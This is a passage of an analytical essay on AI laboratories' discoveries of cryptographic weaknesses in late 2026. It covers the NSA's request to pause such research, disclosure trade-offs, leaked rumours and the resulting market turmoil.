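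Reports of failed attacks are also mostly safe to publish, but if a laboratory lists every system that resisted attack, readers will look closely at any widely used system missing from the list. Laboratories could avoid this by reporting only on proposed standards, or by delaying the whole list until the embargo ends. They could also share the results privately with a group of cryptographers, though a larger group would make leaks more likely.

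### Stopping the research

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography and to leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. According to The Block, Reuters reported on December 6 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work. One source said that Anthropic had been holding off since October.

Other accounts are less definite. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the joint statement as a sign that the two companies were still running tests. A Turkish report on the Axios story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds that it is unclear which companies complied. The companies may have stopped looking for new attacks while continuing pre-release tests of their models' capabilities.

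The NSA is also considering permanent rules, according to Reuters. The rules would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms, and give the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these proposals would become formal requirements.

These proposals resemble the strong version of Hagendorff's conclusion, in which researchers do not study certain questions. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. A pause by three of the few companies with models this strong does reduce the number of people likely to make the next discovery, but that benefit will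 shrink as others catch up.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) defends continued research on the grounds that testing cryptography strengthens it. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, also says the recent findings do not show that current encryption is failing, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic cite her to support their view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

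Her argument fits HAWK well, because researchers found the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme. It is harder to apply to old cryptography that people cannot replace quickly, since every new attack creates another secret to protect. But researchers have to test the new standards while there is still time to change them. If companies pause all cryptography research, they also stop looking for weaknesses in the methods that everyone is now adopting. A pause limited to attacks on systems already being phased out would sacrifice much less useful research.

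The companies have a commercial interest in presenting this work as responsible and in avoiding government controls. The NSA's interests are mixed too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a NIST standard. According to Freedom Bunker, NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014, and the House voted 383 to 43 in 2015 to stop NIST from using its funds to consult the NSA or the CIA about altering standards. The measure never became law.

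A vendor usually wants to fix a flaw in its own product, but an agency that breaks codes may prefer to exploit one. The NSA publicly urged people to replace the vulnerable cryptography, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to exploit the weakness. Even so, a rule that gave the NSA early access to reports would be easier to trust if an agency with purely defensive duties received them at the same time.

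### Rumours and markets

The rumours started before the lattice papers came out. On November 25, Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain that the laboratories were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. The next day, Nature published a story speculating about a breakthrough, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). Elon Musk then said he had heard that a leading laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA.

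The secret also leaked when Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano and said he had been briefed on Anthropic's main paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title on November 29. The hash was meant to conceal the title, but somebody had worked out the title by the next morning. A title is much easier to guess than a whole paper, and people can check each guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a string of random characters to the title before hashing it.

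Mallory Knodel thinks it would have been better if everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. That would have been better, but a disclosure plan is unlikely to work if it depends on everyone online being patient. The wait also affected people who had spread no rumours, such as the engineers who had to tell their employers whether RSA was still safe.

On November 30, Anthropic said that the lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. This was true, and it briefly calmed people down. NPR reported that fears of a finding that would make modern cryptography useless had proved unfounded. Two days later, the government announced that AI companies had found other weaknesses in cryptography that was in use. Anthropic had probably reported its own by then, so its statement was accurate about the papers but gave readers too reassuring a picture of what the company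 knew.

That made later denials less convincing. On December 4, Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, falsely claimed that there was a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can, including breaking RSA. Hardly anyone would have taken the claim seriously in a normal week, but Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it publicly.

Bitcoin fell below $49,000 on December 4 for the first time since February 2024, and two days later it was down more than 20% over the week, according to The Block. The secrecy may not have caused all of that fall, since some investors may have reacted sensibly to real news about cryptography, and prices also move for other reasons. But investors who did not know which systems were affected or how badly had to allow for the worst. Anthropic's share price, by contrast, rose 15% amid the earlier rumours, Metz reports in *AI has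 not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*.

Some of the confusion would have been easy to avoid. After the NSA's warning on December 2, the investor Nic Carter could not tell whether it concerned older cryptography or the lattice methods meant to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic clarified on December 5 that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They could probably have said so three days earlier, because this would have assured users that it was safe to keep migrating and given attackers very little beyond what the government's advice had already implied.
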